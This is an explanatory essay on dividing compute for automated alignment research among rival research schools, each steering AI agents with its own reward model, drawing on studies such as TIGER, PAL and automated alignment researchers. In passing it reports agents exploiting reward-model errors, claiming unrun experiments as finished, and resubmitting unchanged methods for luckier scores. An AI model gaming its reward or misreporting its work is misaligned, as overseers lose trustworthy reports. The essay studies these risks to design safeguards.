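# Dividing automated alignment research among rival schools, each with its own reward model

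## The allocation problem and the parts it is built from

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Until recently people did almost all of it, but AI agents now do a growing share. They propose experiments, run them and report the results, many at a time and cheaply. How much alignment research a laboratory or funder gets therefore increasingly depends on how much computing power (compute) it uses.

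Alignment researchers have long disagreed about which lines of work can succeed, and compute used for one is unavailable to the others. Whoever holds the budget has to divide it without a measure of progress that all sides accept. One possible design is to train a separate reward model on each camp's judgments, use each model to steer its own group of AI agents, and divide the compute among the camps as a portfolio.

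### Schools and what they count as progress

A school, in what follows, is a group of alignment researchers who share a view of the problem and of what counts as progress. An agenda is the programme of research that a school pursues. Four examples give the range:

- Iterative alignment adjusts a model's behaviour through further training, and counts it as progress when the model fails less often on tests for deception, flattery and the like.
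- Interpretability studies what happens inside a model, and counts it as progress when an account of the internal mechanism correctly predicts behaviour.
- Control starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its overseers, and counts it as progress when safeguards still extract useful work from such a model and block sabotage.
- Agent foundations looks for exact definitions of notions such as agency and optimisation, and counts it as progress when a definition or theorem would still hold for systems far more capable than today's.

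These camps differ in size. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense" and is funded by most of the industry. Its estimate for unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, is 10 to 50. The camps overlap, since the review lists some researchers under several agendas. The favoured school is the one that most researchers or funders currently think most promising, and a minority school is one that few of them back.

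Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions that no one can yet test. According to Arb Research's summary, iterative alignment assumes that AI progress is generally smooth and that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice, among a dozen or so other things. Suppose a new training method halves the failure rate on a deception benchmark. Someone who accepts those assumptions will call that progress, but someone who rejects the one about deception has to consider that the model may have become better at hiding. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) reports an even wider split over conceptual work, which is research that relies on argument because no experiment can yet settle the question. Some people think it is basically the only kind of research that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant.

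### What an automated alignment researcher does

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran nine AARs in parallel, each built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a sealed-off computer, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code and a remote server that scored every idea the agent submitted. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and left it to work out the rest.

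Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set up a more orderly loop. Four agents first survey the literature. Five AARs then work on one kind of failure, such as flattery or deception. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper before it has any results. A monitoring model checks the code for shortcuts. The AAR then trains a small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and a separate program scores the outcome. This cycle repeats for up to 48 hours.

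All this is cheap by the standards of research. Wen and colleagues' nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the compute for training models. Chen and colleagues report a lower cost of roughly $4 an hour, but this covers only running the language model. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who design the tests and check the findings, and their work may come to matter most. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor taste in choosing them, in which case the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

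### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Both projects picked problems that come with a score. The agents of Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. Wen and colleagues call such a problem outcome-gradable, meaning that a test can score success without an expert judging it.

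Most alignment research is harder to evaluate. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem, since anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. The problem is fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment on them is systematically flawed.

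Alignment research requires an unusual number of fuzzy judgments. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, testing it and adjusting, but they cannot safely test whether a very capable model would turn on its users by giving it the chance to do so. They therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge what the results mean for the system they care about, even when those results are clear-cut benchmark scores.

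### Reward models, and whose ratings they learn

Where no test exists, expert opinion is the nearest substitute. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it for questions that have neither an accessible true answer nor an accepted method for finding one. The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other fields. People rated each critique on its strength, its correctness, how central a point it attacked, and several other qualities. Rating even a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. A single author supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a model trained on this dataset would largely learn one person's judgment.

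Asking a language model for the ratings would be simpler, but language models were poor at this when last tested. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. In August 2026 the best model was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

To get more use out of a limited supply of ratings, developers train a reward model on outputs that people or other AI systems have already rated, until it can predict the scores those raters would give to new ones. The reward model can then guide a research agent in two ways. The simpler way is selection, in which the agent drafts, say, twenty proposals, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one gets the compute. The other is reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to produce high-scoring proposals more often.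 Reinforcement learning affects the agent's work more deeply, but it also makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TIGER* that an agent may earn high scores for polished descriptions or repackaged literature that the original rater would not have liked any better.

Whose ratings should the model learn? Carlsmith raises the difficulty in passing: if the goal is to automate research at the level of the top human experts, the top "according to who?" Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers, four to each set of proposals. Before discussion, they agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. In recordings of the discussions, about 37% of the differences came from mishaps: a rater had misread the proposal or did not know of earlier work, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal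 answered the question. Another 44% were deeper disagreements. In 23% of cases the raters had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the ratings that raters felt strongly confident about raised agreement to 68%.

These ten people came from two safety research programmes and all did empirical work. Nobody chose them to represent rival schools. Raters from agent foundations and iterative alignment would probably disagree more, and more often for the deeper reasons, but this is a guess. But Cooper and colleagues point out that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good, so ratings of particular arguments might conflict less than ratings of whole research proposals.

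### One pooled model or one per school

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute to divide among three schools. School A is the favoured school, B is a minority school and C is a small minority. A might be iterative alignment, B control and C agent foundations, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on which schools they are. If one unit covered 1,000 AAR-hours at the $22 rate, the budget would be $2.2 million.

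The obvious first approach is to train one reward model on everyone's ratings. Suppose 70% of the raters belong to school A, 20% to B and 10% to C, raters score each proposal from 1 to 5, and the pooled model learns the average score exactly.

| Proposal | A's rating | B's rating | C's rating | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best idea | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| B's best idea | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
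| C's best idea | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| A compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

An agent that pursues the highest pooled score will work on A's idea, and then on A's next idea, so School A, with 70% of the raters, gets all 100 units of compute. Giving the three schools equal weight does not help the minority schools. Each school's best idea then averages 2.3 while the compromise still scores 3.0, so the agents use the compute on work that no one thinks is especially good. In both cases the pooled scores determine how the compute is divided, although no one chose that division. Nor could anyone tell from the score of 3.8 that two of the three schools thought A's idea was worthless.

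Pooling helps if raters differ mainly because they misread things, since an average cancels the errors and a single model has more ratings to learn from. The 37% classed as mishaps in the TASTE discussions are disagreements of this kind. But an average also treats the other 44% as noise around a true value, when they may be the differences that separate the schools.

The alternative is a per-school reward model, trained only on the ratings of one school's researchers. Each school's model then ranks that school's own idea first, which makes the conflict visible. Separate models also remove one source of correlated failure, in which several agendas fail together because they share an assumption, a method or an AI model. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. But if all three schools use agents built on the same language model,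 the agents still share whatever blind spots that model has.

A school's reward model predicts whether the school's members will approve of a piece of research, and on tasks that are hard to supervise, approval is weak evidence of correctness. Training weakens that evidence further, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If school A is mistaken about deception, giving it more compute produces more research that its members find convincing but that may still be wrong. This danger is the main reason to fund several schools.

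Having separate models separates two decisions that the pooled model had merged. The first is which proposals to run within a school, which can be decided using the school's own reward model. The second is how many of the 100 units each school receives. In the table each school gives its own best idea a 5, so the scores can't show whether to split the units 70, 20 and 10, split them evenly, or give them all to A, and a person has to choose. Bowkis and colleagues class allocating resources between research directions as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and they expect people to keep that job even late in the process of automation, in a role like that of a funding body judging the work it has paid for.

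### What exists so far

Most of the parts exist separately. AARs work on problems whose outcomes can be graded. Researchers have collected expert ratings of safety proposals and of conceptual arguments. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier system with a pooled model of scientific taste, which learned a single judge from citation patterns and used it to train an idea generator. Their own system comes closest to the separate design, with one reward model for each researcher, though it covers research in general and its raters were two doctoral students and three language models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives some reason to think that steering is worthwhile. It reports, from a study of agents that build benchmarks, that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

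Nobody appears to have published a system that trains a reward model on the ratings of each declared rival school in alignment, sets AARs to work under each model, and divides compute among the schools. The first two steps extend methods that already work on a smaller scale. The third has no existing AI system to learn from, and most of what anyone can say about it comes from other fields where people have had to split money among projects whose prospects they could not agree on.

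## Training a reward model for each school and testing whether the models differ

To build one reward model per school, a laboratory must choose raters from each school, have them all rate the same research ideas, and train a model on each school's ratings. It then freezes the models so that their scoring stops changing. Before using them to select proposals or to train the agents that write proposals, it should check that the models differ. If two models rank ideas in nearly the same order, the laboratory has spent money on a redundant model and will give one view two schools' shares of the compute.

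The closest existing case is TIGER, a system in which Gu and colleagues gave each researcher a separate reward model. It is evidence of how well a model learns one person's taste, but not of how well a group's ratings combine.

### Choosing raters and ideas

The simplest way to find raters is to ask researchers which school they belong to, but some would name several. The alternative is to group people by their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two clusters, those who thought of AI as a controllable tool and those who thought of it as an uncontrollable agent. A laboratory that finds its schools this way has to test whether they differ on new ideas, because groups formed from a set of ratings will always look different on those same ratings.

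Each school also needs enough raters, and more ratings from the same people do not make up for having too few. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. For a given model and a large number of raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

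√((W/n + B) / m)

m is the number of raters and n is the number of ratings per rater. W is how much the model's error varies within one person's ratings, and B is how much it varies between people. Suppose W is 4, B is 1 and the school collects 2,000 ratings. Two raters giving 1,000 each produce a value of 0.71, while twenty giving 100 each produce 0.23. Extra ratings per person shrink only the W term, so a model trained on ratings from two members of the school will mostly learn about those two people.

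All the schools should rate the same ideas, including their rivals'. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that a realistic intervention may promote alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another. A laboratory will notice such a case only if both schools have rated the intervention. Some topics are also more divisive than others. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, ratings varied most for work on implementing safety mechanisms, as opposed to evaluating risks. Ideas on divisive topics are useful for training, but a test made up entirely of them would exaggerate the difference between schools, so the test ideas should be a random sample of what the agents propose.

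It is better not to give the schools a common scoring guide. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, attribute uniform ratings to strict rubrics, citing a large collection of image preferences in which different raters agreed on 94% of pairs. A school's statement of its values is also a poor substitute for ratings. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, modelled nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the model lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine and raised it for one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising.

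### How TIGER learns a researcher's taste

Gu and colleagues started from 400 real requests for research ideas, in fields from machine learning to law. Five language models each answered every request with one idea, which gave 2,000 ideas. Two PhD researchers gave every idea a single score from −2 to 2. Three AI raters, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave every idea seven scores from 0 to 100, for qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

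For each rater, the team trained a separate copy of the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 320 of the requests and kept 80 for checking. Training reduces a set of losses, which are penalties for wrong predictions. The main loss, for ranking, converts a rater's scores for the five ideas under one request into shares that add up to one, and penalises the model if its scores imply different shares. On the human scale, an idea rated one point above another gets about seven times its share, and ideas with equal ratings get equal shares. This loss depends only on score differences within a request, so adding one point to all of a rater's scores would not change it.

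A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, penalises errors in the score itself. It is a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that one odd rating doesn't dominate. For the AI raters, a third loss does the same for each of the seven component scores.

A school could use this recipe with very little change. The laboratory would apply the ranking loss to each member's ratings separately and add up the results, so that harsh and generous members count equally.

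### Matched and mismatched models

Gu and colleagues tested every model against every rater's scores on the 80 remaining requests. They took pairs of ideas for the same request that the rater had scored differently, and counted how often the model ranked them in the same order as the rater. Guessing would get 50%. In the table, each row is a rater and each column is the model that learned from the named rater.

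| Whose ratings | PhD 1's model | PhD 2's model | Haiku's model | Gemini's model | Terra's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | **76.56%** | 74.67% | 54.44% | 60.49% | 67.11% |
| PhD 2 | 74.64% | **79.96%** | 45.81% | 52.97% | 61.96% |
| Haiku | 71.74% | 60.00% | **91.74%** | 90.71% | 82.71% |
| Gemini | 71.08% | 60.28% | 91.26% | **91.90%** | 83.55% |
| Terra | 67.29% | 59.92% | 76.81% | 76.01% | **77.35%** |

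The matched model, in bold, does best in every row, so the models learned something specific to each rater. Haiku's model orders only 45.81% of PhD 2's pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A laboratory that used Haiku as a cheap stand-in for PhD 2 would steer its agents more or less at random. The set-up may explain some of this mismatch, because the AI raters' models were also given a literature review, unlike the PhD researchers' models.

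The two PhD researchers are much closer to each other. On PhD 1's ratings, the matched model scored 76.56% and PhD 2's model scored 74.67%. The percentages in that row fit a total of 529 usable pairs, which would mean the matched model got ten more right. On PhD 2's ratings, the gap is 5.32 points, or about 26 pairs out of 489. Haiku and Gemini are closer still. Each one's model predicts the other's ratings with accuracy within about a point of the matched model's, so if they were two schools, one reward model could serve both.

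Comparing the models on only one set of ratings could be misleading. On Terra's ratings, Haiku's model trails Terra's own by only half a point, but on Haiku's ratings, Terra's model trails Haiku's by nine. The gap is probably smaller on Terra's ratings because they are harder to predict. Even Terra's own model gets only 77% of them right, which leaves less room for a gap.

### A test for merging or splitting schools

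To test whether the reward models of schools A and B differ, the laboratory can measure how much more accurately A's model predicts A's ratings than B's model does, and how much more accurately B's model predicts B's ratings than A's model does. It then averages the two gaps. Before running the test, the laboratory has to decide how large an average gap would justify separate models, such as 5 percentage points.

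The average gap comes with sampling error, which the laboratory can estimate with a bootstrap. From its 80 test requests it draws 80 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It does this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It should draw whole requests and not single pairs, because a model that misjudges one idea can get all four of that idea's pairs wrong. The decision then depends on where the range falls:

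- If the whole range is above 5 points, keep the schools separate.
- If the whole range is below 5 points, merge them.
- If the range includes 5 points, collect more ratings.

The third outcome is needed because a small test can miss a difference that exists. Gu and colleagues give bootstrap ranges for two comparisons between AI raters, extending about 3 points to either side of the gap, but none for the PhD researchers. If the same 3 points applied to the researchers, the gap of 1.89 on PhD 1's ratings could easily be zero, while the gap of 5.32 on PhD 2's probably could not. The average gap is 3.6, with a range from about 0.6 to 6.6, so the laboratory would need more ratings. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of test requests, so reducing it to the 1.4 points that would settle this case would take roughly 370 requests instead of 80. Haiku and Gemini, with an average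 gap of 0.8, would merge.

TIGER's own gaps are probably a little too large, because the team used the same 80 requests to test each model and to decide when to stop training it. This favours the matched model in every row. A proper test needs requests that were not used at any point in training.

Two groups of people will differ somewhat even if the school labels mean nothing, a problem that does not arise with individual raters. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare AI-written research ideas in pairs. Although nobody had sorted these researchers into rival camps, two who saw the same pair agreed about overall quality only 56.8% of the time. They could also call a tie or reject both ideas, which makes agreement harder. To test whether a school label carries any information, the laboratory can train school A's model without one of A's members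 and check whether it predicts that person's choices better than B's model does. It should repeat this for every member, and the bootstrap should resample raters as well as requests.

The same person's ratings can also change over time. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been tiny, since all the percentages they report are multiples of 12.5%. Still, a laboratory should have its raters repeat some ratings before it treats a one-point difference between schools as a difference in outlook.

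The test result affects the budget. If three schools divide the 100 units equally, school A gets 33. If A's members declare themselves two schools, there are four shares of 25 and A's members get 50. Basing the rule for splitting schools on measured differences makes this harder, particularly if the laboratory also guarantees each school a minimum.

### Separate models or a shared one

Fully separate models need a lot of ratings. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained reward models to imitate an expert's grading of plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for the human expert. The version that worked fully with the fewest grades began with 3,000 graded plans and needed 1,500 more at each update. At ten minutes per plan, the first 3,000 would take a human 500 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen,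 Wen and Kirchner paid their human researchers, that would cost $75,000, the price of about 3.4 of the 100 units in the running example. School A can probably supply 500 hours, but if school C has only five members, each would have to spend 100 hours on grading.

A small school can instead share most of a model with the others. In the design that Barreto and colleagues propose, everyone's ratings train a common set of features, and each rater has a short list of weights for how much each feature matters:

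score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Suppose one feature measures whether a result would still hold for far more capable systems, and another measures whether an experiment could settle the question soon. A theorem scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and a new training method scores 0.2 and 0.9. School A weights the features 0.2 and 0.8, so it gives the theorem 0.26 and the training method 0.76. School C weights them 0.9 and 0.1, so it gives the theorem 0.82 and the training method 0.27. In practice, training would produce dozens of features, all unnamed.

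A new rater needs only enough examples to set the weights, because the features already exist. About 30 were enough in Barreto and colleagues' tests, or five hours' work at ten minutes each. Most of those raters were artificial, though, with simple preferences about things such as the length of an answer. The features also have to come from training that keeps track of who gave each rating. When the researchers fitted personal weights to features from an ordinary pooled model, the result was no better than the pooled model alone. School C's ratings should therefore be part of the shared training from the start. Otherwise, there may be no feature for something that C cares about but A and B ignore.

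In PAL, Chen and colleagues describe each rater as a mixture of a few typical raters. This suits researchers who are split between schools. When the team built strong differences into a set of image preferences, PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices, compared with 75.4% for a single pooled model. On real preferences between text summaries, using five typical raters instead of one raised accuracy only from 59.28% to 59.66%. In simulations with too few ratings per person, modelling the differences between raters made predictions worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adapts PAL to estimate a new person's mixture from their five latest posts. A school's published papers might serve the same purpose, but that is a guess.

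The shared part could also come from a much larger dataset. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which would collect more citations, and raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. But larger schools have more people to cite one another, so a judge like this would probably start out favouring school A.

School A supplies most of the ratings, so the features a shared model learns will mostly reflect what A notices, and an error in them will affect every school. A shared model will also tend to make small schools look more alike than they are, so the laboratory should compare the ratings of B's and C's members directly before merging the two schools based on such a model. A reasonable arrangement is to give A its own model, start C on the shared one, and move C to a separate model once the separate model predicts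 C's held-back ratings better.

### Training agents against a frozen model

Once the reward models were frozen, Gu and colleagues trained an idea generator for each rater, starting from the smaller language model Qwen3-8B. The generator writes eight ideas for each request. Another model rewrites them in neutral language, so that hype earns nothing, and the rater's reward model scores the rewritten versions. A third model, the quality judge, checks the original ideas for general faults. The generator's reward is

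reward = taste score − quality penalties − penalties for bad format or excess length

Training then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like those that beat the others for the same request. At this stage, Tong and colleagues use a judge that compares each idea with every other idea in its group instead of giving it a numerical score. The reward is the share of comparisons that the idea wins.

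The raters then compared their own generator's ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, without knowing which was which. Terra preferred its own generator's ideas in 46 of 76 comparisons, Gemini in 52 and Haiku in 43. PhD 1 did so in 19 of 30 and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Only Gemini's result is clearly better than chance, and even the two PhD researchers' combined 36 out of 60 could be luck. The taste scores also rose, but each reward model has its own scale, so the gains aren't comparable between raters.

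A laboratory with several schools would learn more from testing whether raters prefer their own generator to another rater's. The three AI raters did in 128 of 180 comparisons. Gemini and Haiku preferred their own generators to each other's in 38 of 60, although their reward models had looked almost interchangeable. That could be chance, but training may also turn a small difference in taste into a larger difference in output. It would be sensible to repeat the merge-or-split test on ideas from trained generators before merging two schools permanently. Gu and colleagues did not test whether the PhD researchers preferred their own generators, though that result would be the most informative about human schools.

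TIGER collects no new ratings once the reward model is frozen, which Ye and Benton found to be risky. When they trained against a reward model without updating it, the expert's own grades rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps, as the agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes. They therefore stop at that point, have the expert grade fresh work, update the reward model and start again. On the alignment plans, this did as well as training directly on the expert's grades, with a tenth as many grades.

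The expert's written reasons also mattered. In a parallel test on short stories, reward models that learned only from the scores broke down within 200 steps in every round. So each school's raters should explain every rating. General statements of criteria did not help the models of Lin and colleagues, but an explanation written at the time of rating is more likely to match the score. However, Ye and Benton's expert was a language model, and people's explanations may be less reliable.

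### Why a school's taste is not enough

Gu and colleagues also retrained Terra's generator with one part missing each time and had Terra compare the results with the full version. The full version won 45 of 76 comparisons against the one without neutral rewriting, which could be chance. It won 51 against the one without the taste model and 69 against the one without the quality judge.

Nine times out of ten, Terra itself turned down ideas from a generator trained on a model of Terra's taste, with checks only on format and length. The most likely explanation is that the generator found flaws in the reward model, as Ye and Benton's agents did. This was one experiment with one AI rater, and human raters might react differently. Still, it is a strong reason not to train a school's agents on that school's approval alone, even if the only aim is to please the school.

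Selecting from drafts is the safer alternative, but TIGER offers little evidence that it works well. Terra preferred the trained generator to the best of eight untrained drafts in 60 of 76 comparisons, the same result as against a single untrained draft. But the selection used only the taste score, so the missing quality checks may explain part of the result.

Peer review looks like a natural source for a quality check that belongs to no school. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on 24,445 review records from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. On 100 later papers, the model correctly predicted whether the average rating was above the acceptance borderline 72% of the time, compared with 65% for human researchers, but a sample of 100 is too small to establish that difference. *AlphaResearch* then used the model to screen ideas for a computer program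 that packs circles into a square. The model rejected 151 ideas, and 108 of them (71.5%) failed to run when tried.

Ideas often failed despite this filter. On this problem, 28.9% of programs succeeded and about 71% failed. The two figures may cover different parts of the run, but the filter seems to have done no better than rejecting ideas at random. Yu and colleagues warn that review scores differ from usefulness. When trying an idea takes few resources, running it is a better check than a model of what reviewers like.

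Ideas that nobody can test quickly still need a general judge, and its criteria will affect the schools differently. TIGER's judge scores faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Alignment schools disagree especially about significance and feasibility. A judge that gives little weight to definitions of agency would penalise nearly everything from school C, and would bring back the pooled opinion that separate models were supposed to remove. The laboratory could leave significance to each school's own model and limit the common judge to faults that every school recognises, such as invented results or an experiment that does not address its own question. Before any agent trains on the common judge's scores, each school should also review a sample of the ideas that the judge marked down.

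## Comparing progress and prospects between schools

Suppose school A tells the budget holder that its reward model's average score for the school's ideas rose by 1.1 points last quarter, and school B reports a rise of 0.6. This doesn't show that A is doing better or should get more compute, because the two reward models learned from different people and may use different scales. Even if the scores were comparable, they would only measure how much each school likes its recent work, and they could rise even if the school's agenda had no chance of succeeding.

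### What a point of reward is worth

In the TIGER project, Gu and colleagues trained an idea generator against each AI rater's reward model and recorded how much the scores that model gave rose. All three models use a scale from 0 to 7. The table shows these gains alongside the results of blind comparisons in which each rater chose between its own generator's ideas and GPT-4.1's.

| Rater | Score before | Score after | Gain | Win rate against GPT-4.1 |
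|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 4.00 | 4.57 | 0.57 | 60.5% |
| Haiku | 3.64 | 4.77 | 1.13 | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 3.75 | 4.85 | 1.10 | 68.4% |

Haiku's generator had the largest gain but the lowest win rate. Terra's had half the gain and won slightly more often. With only 76 comparisons per rater, each win rate is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the true order may differ. The gain is also measured against the untrained generator, while the win rate is measured against GPT-4.1. Still, a budget holder who saw only the gains would have treated Haiku's and Gemini's generators as equals, although their win rates are 12 points apart.

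The human and AI raters' scores are on different scales. The two PhD researchers' models score from −2 to 2, so a gain of 1.1 would cover more than a quarter of their scale but only about a sixth of the AI raters'. Gu and colleagues did not convert the scores to a common scale, which may also have affected training. They subtracted the same quality penalties from every rater's scores, up to one point for each of five faults. One point is a quarter of the PhD researchers' scale and a seventh of the AI raters', so the same fault may have counted for more in training the PhD researchers' generators.

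Comparing average scores would favour a school whose raters give high scores to ordinary work. Comparing gains removes that advantage but can put the same school at a disadvantage, because a school whose average is already 6 out of 7 can gain at most one point.

The hardest difference to see between schools is how easily agents can exploit each reward model. Over-optimisation occurs when agents raise a reward model's score without improving the work in the judgement of the people whose ratings trained it. Even picking the highest-scoring of many drafts produces a mild form of it. Suppose members' true approval of drafts has a standard deviation of 1 in both schools, and each reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in school A and 1 in school B. Each school picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts. On average, A's winner scores 2.8 points above A's typical draft, and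 A's members like it 2.2 points more. B's winner scores 3.5 points above B's typical draft, so B reports the larger gain, but B's members like the winner only 1.8 points more because B's reward model is less accurate.

Reinforcement learning goes further because it keeps searching for whatever the reward model overrates, as Ye and Benton's agent did. With research ideas, Gu and colleagues expect agents to discover tricks for earning high scores, such as describing experiments as finished when nobody has run them.

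The most direct check is for a school's members to rate a random sample of the new ideas without seeing the model's scores. If the model's scores rise by 1.2 but the members' ratings rise by only 0.6 on the same scale, the laboratory should count a gain of 0.6.

### How a change of scale reverses an allocation

Suppose the laboratory divides its 100 units in proportion to each school's gain. School A's reward model uses a scale of 0 to 7, and B's and C's use −2 to 2. Last quarter A gained 1.4 points, B gained 1.2 and C gained 0.2.

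| How the laboratory measures the gain | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In points | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| As a share of the scale | 36 | 55 | 9 |
| In standard deviations | 33 | 25 | 42 |

The second row divides each gain by the length of the scale, which gives 20% for A, 30% for B and 5% for C. The third row divides each gain by the standard deviation of the scores that the school's reward model gave to the school's starting ideas. If the standard deviations are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.08 for C, the gains become 2, 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations.

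Each school comes first in one of the three rows, although the agents did the same work in every row. School C leads in the last row only because its model gave nearly the same score to every starting idea. Those similar scores could mean that C's raters make very fine distinctions or that its model learned very little.

### Possible common measures

Standardising scores, as in the third row, is the usual way to remove arbitrary units, but it also removes real differences in spread. If B's starting ideas ranged from useless to excellent and A's were all mediocre, standardising would treat the two sets as equally varied, and a small improvement in A would look as large as a big one in B.

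The laboratory can also rank a new idea by mixing it with 100 old ones from the same school and counting how many it beats. Ranks have no units, so stretching or shifting the scale does not change them. But an idea that is slightly better than the other 100 gets the same rank as a breakthrough, and a school whose ideas are all poor still has a best one. Ranks are therefore useful for choosing among one school's proposals and nearly useless for choosing between schools. If the reward model does the ranking, any exploitable errors in it carry over to the ranks.

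Another option is to measure gains from a fixed baseline towards a fixed optimum. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, do this with a "closed fraction":

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. Raising a benchmark score from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap between them, and so does raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, although the second improvement may be much harder. The result also depends on how the laboratory averages across tests. Closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.55 but a geometric mean of only 0.32. Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean so that a method has to improve every benchmark. Schools like C face a larger obstacle, because nobody knows what a perfect score would be for a definition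 of agency.

Schools can also be compared on shared outside tests, which don't depend on any school's reward model. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on one set of benchmarks and never saw another, held-out one. For all ten alignment failures in the study, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a further test that hadn't influenced the choice. They used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, and the chosen methods beat the baseline in almost every setting. When agents had only one benchmark to work on, the gains did not generalise.

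Even when every school takes the same test, the school that tries the most methods has an advantage. Chen and colleagues note that their best result for each failure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Suppose that school A tries 150 methods and school C tries 20, that all the methods are equally good, and that the scores differ only by luck. A's best score will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and C's about 1.9. Giving A more compute would let it try even more methods, and its higher best score would then seem to justify the extra compute. The laboratory should rerun each school's winning method and count only the new score. It also needs to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including some in which the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

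A shared test can compare schools only on the kinds of progress it measures. Benchmarks for deception and flattery suit a school that works on iterative alignment, but they are less suitable for control and do not measure progress in agent foundations. A school that expects models to hide their intentions will also dispute what a better deception score means.

Review by people outside the school covers more kinds of work, but these reviewers belong to other schools. An interpretability researcher who thinks conceptual work is irrelevant will mark it down however good it is. The laboratory can reduce this problem by asking outsiders to look for errors and unsupported claims, since Cooper and colleagues suggest that people who reject a conclusion can still agree on the quality of an objection. But then the reviewers no longer judge the work's importance, which is usually what the schools disagree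 about.

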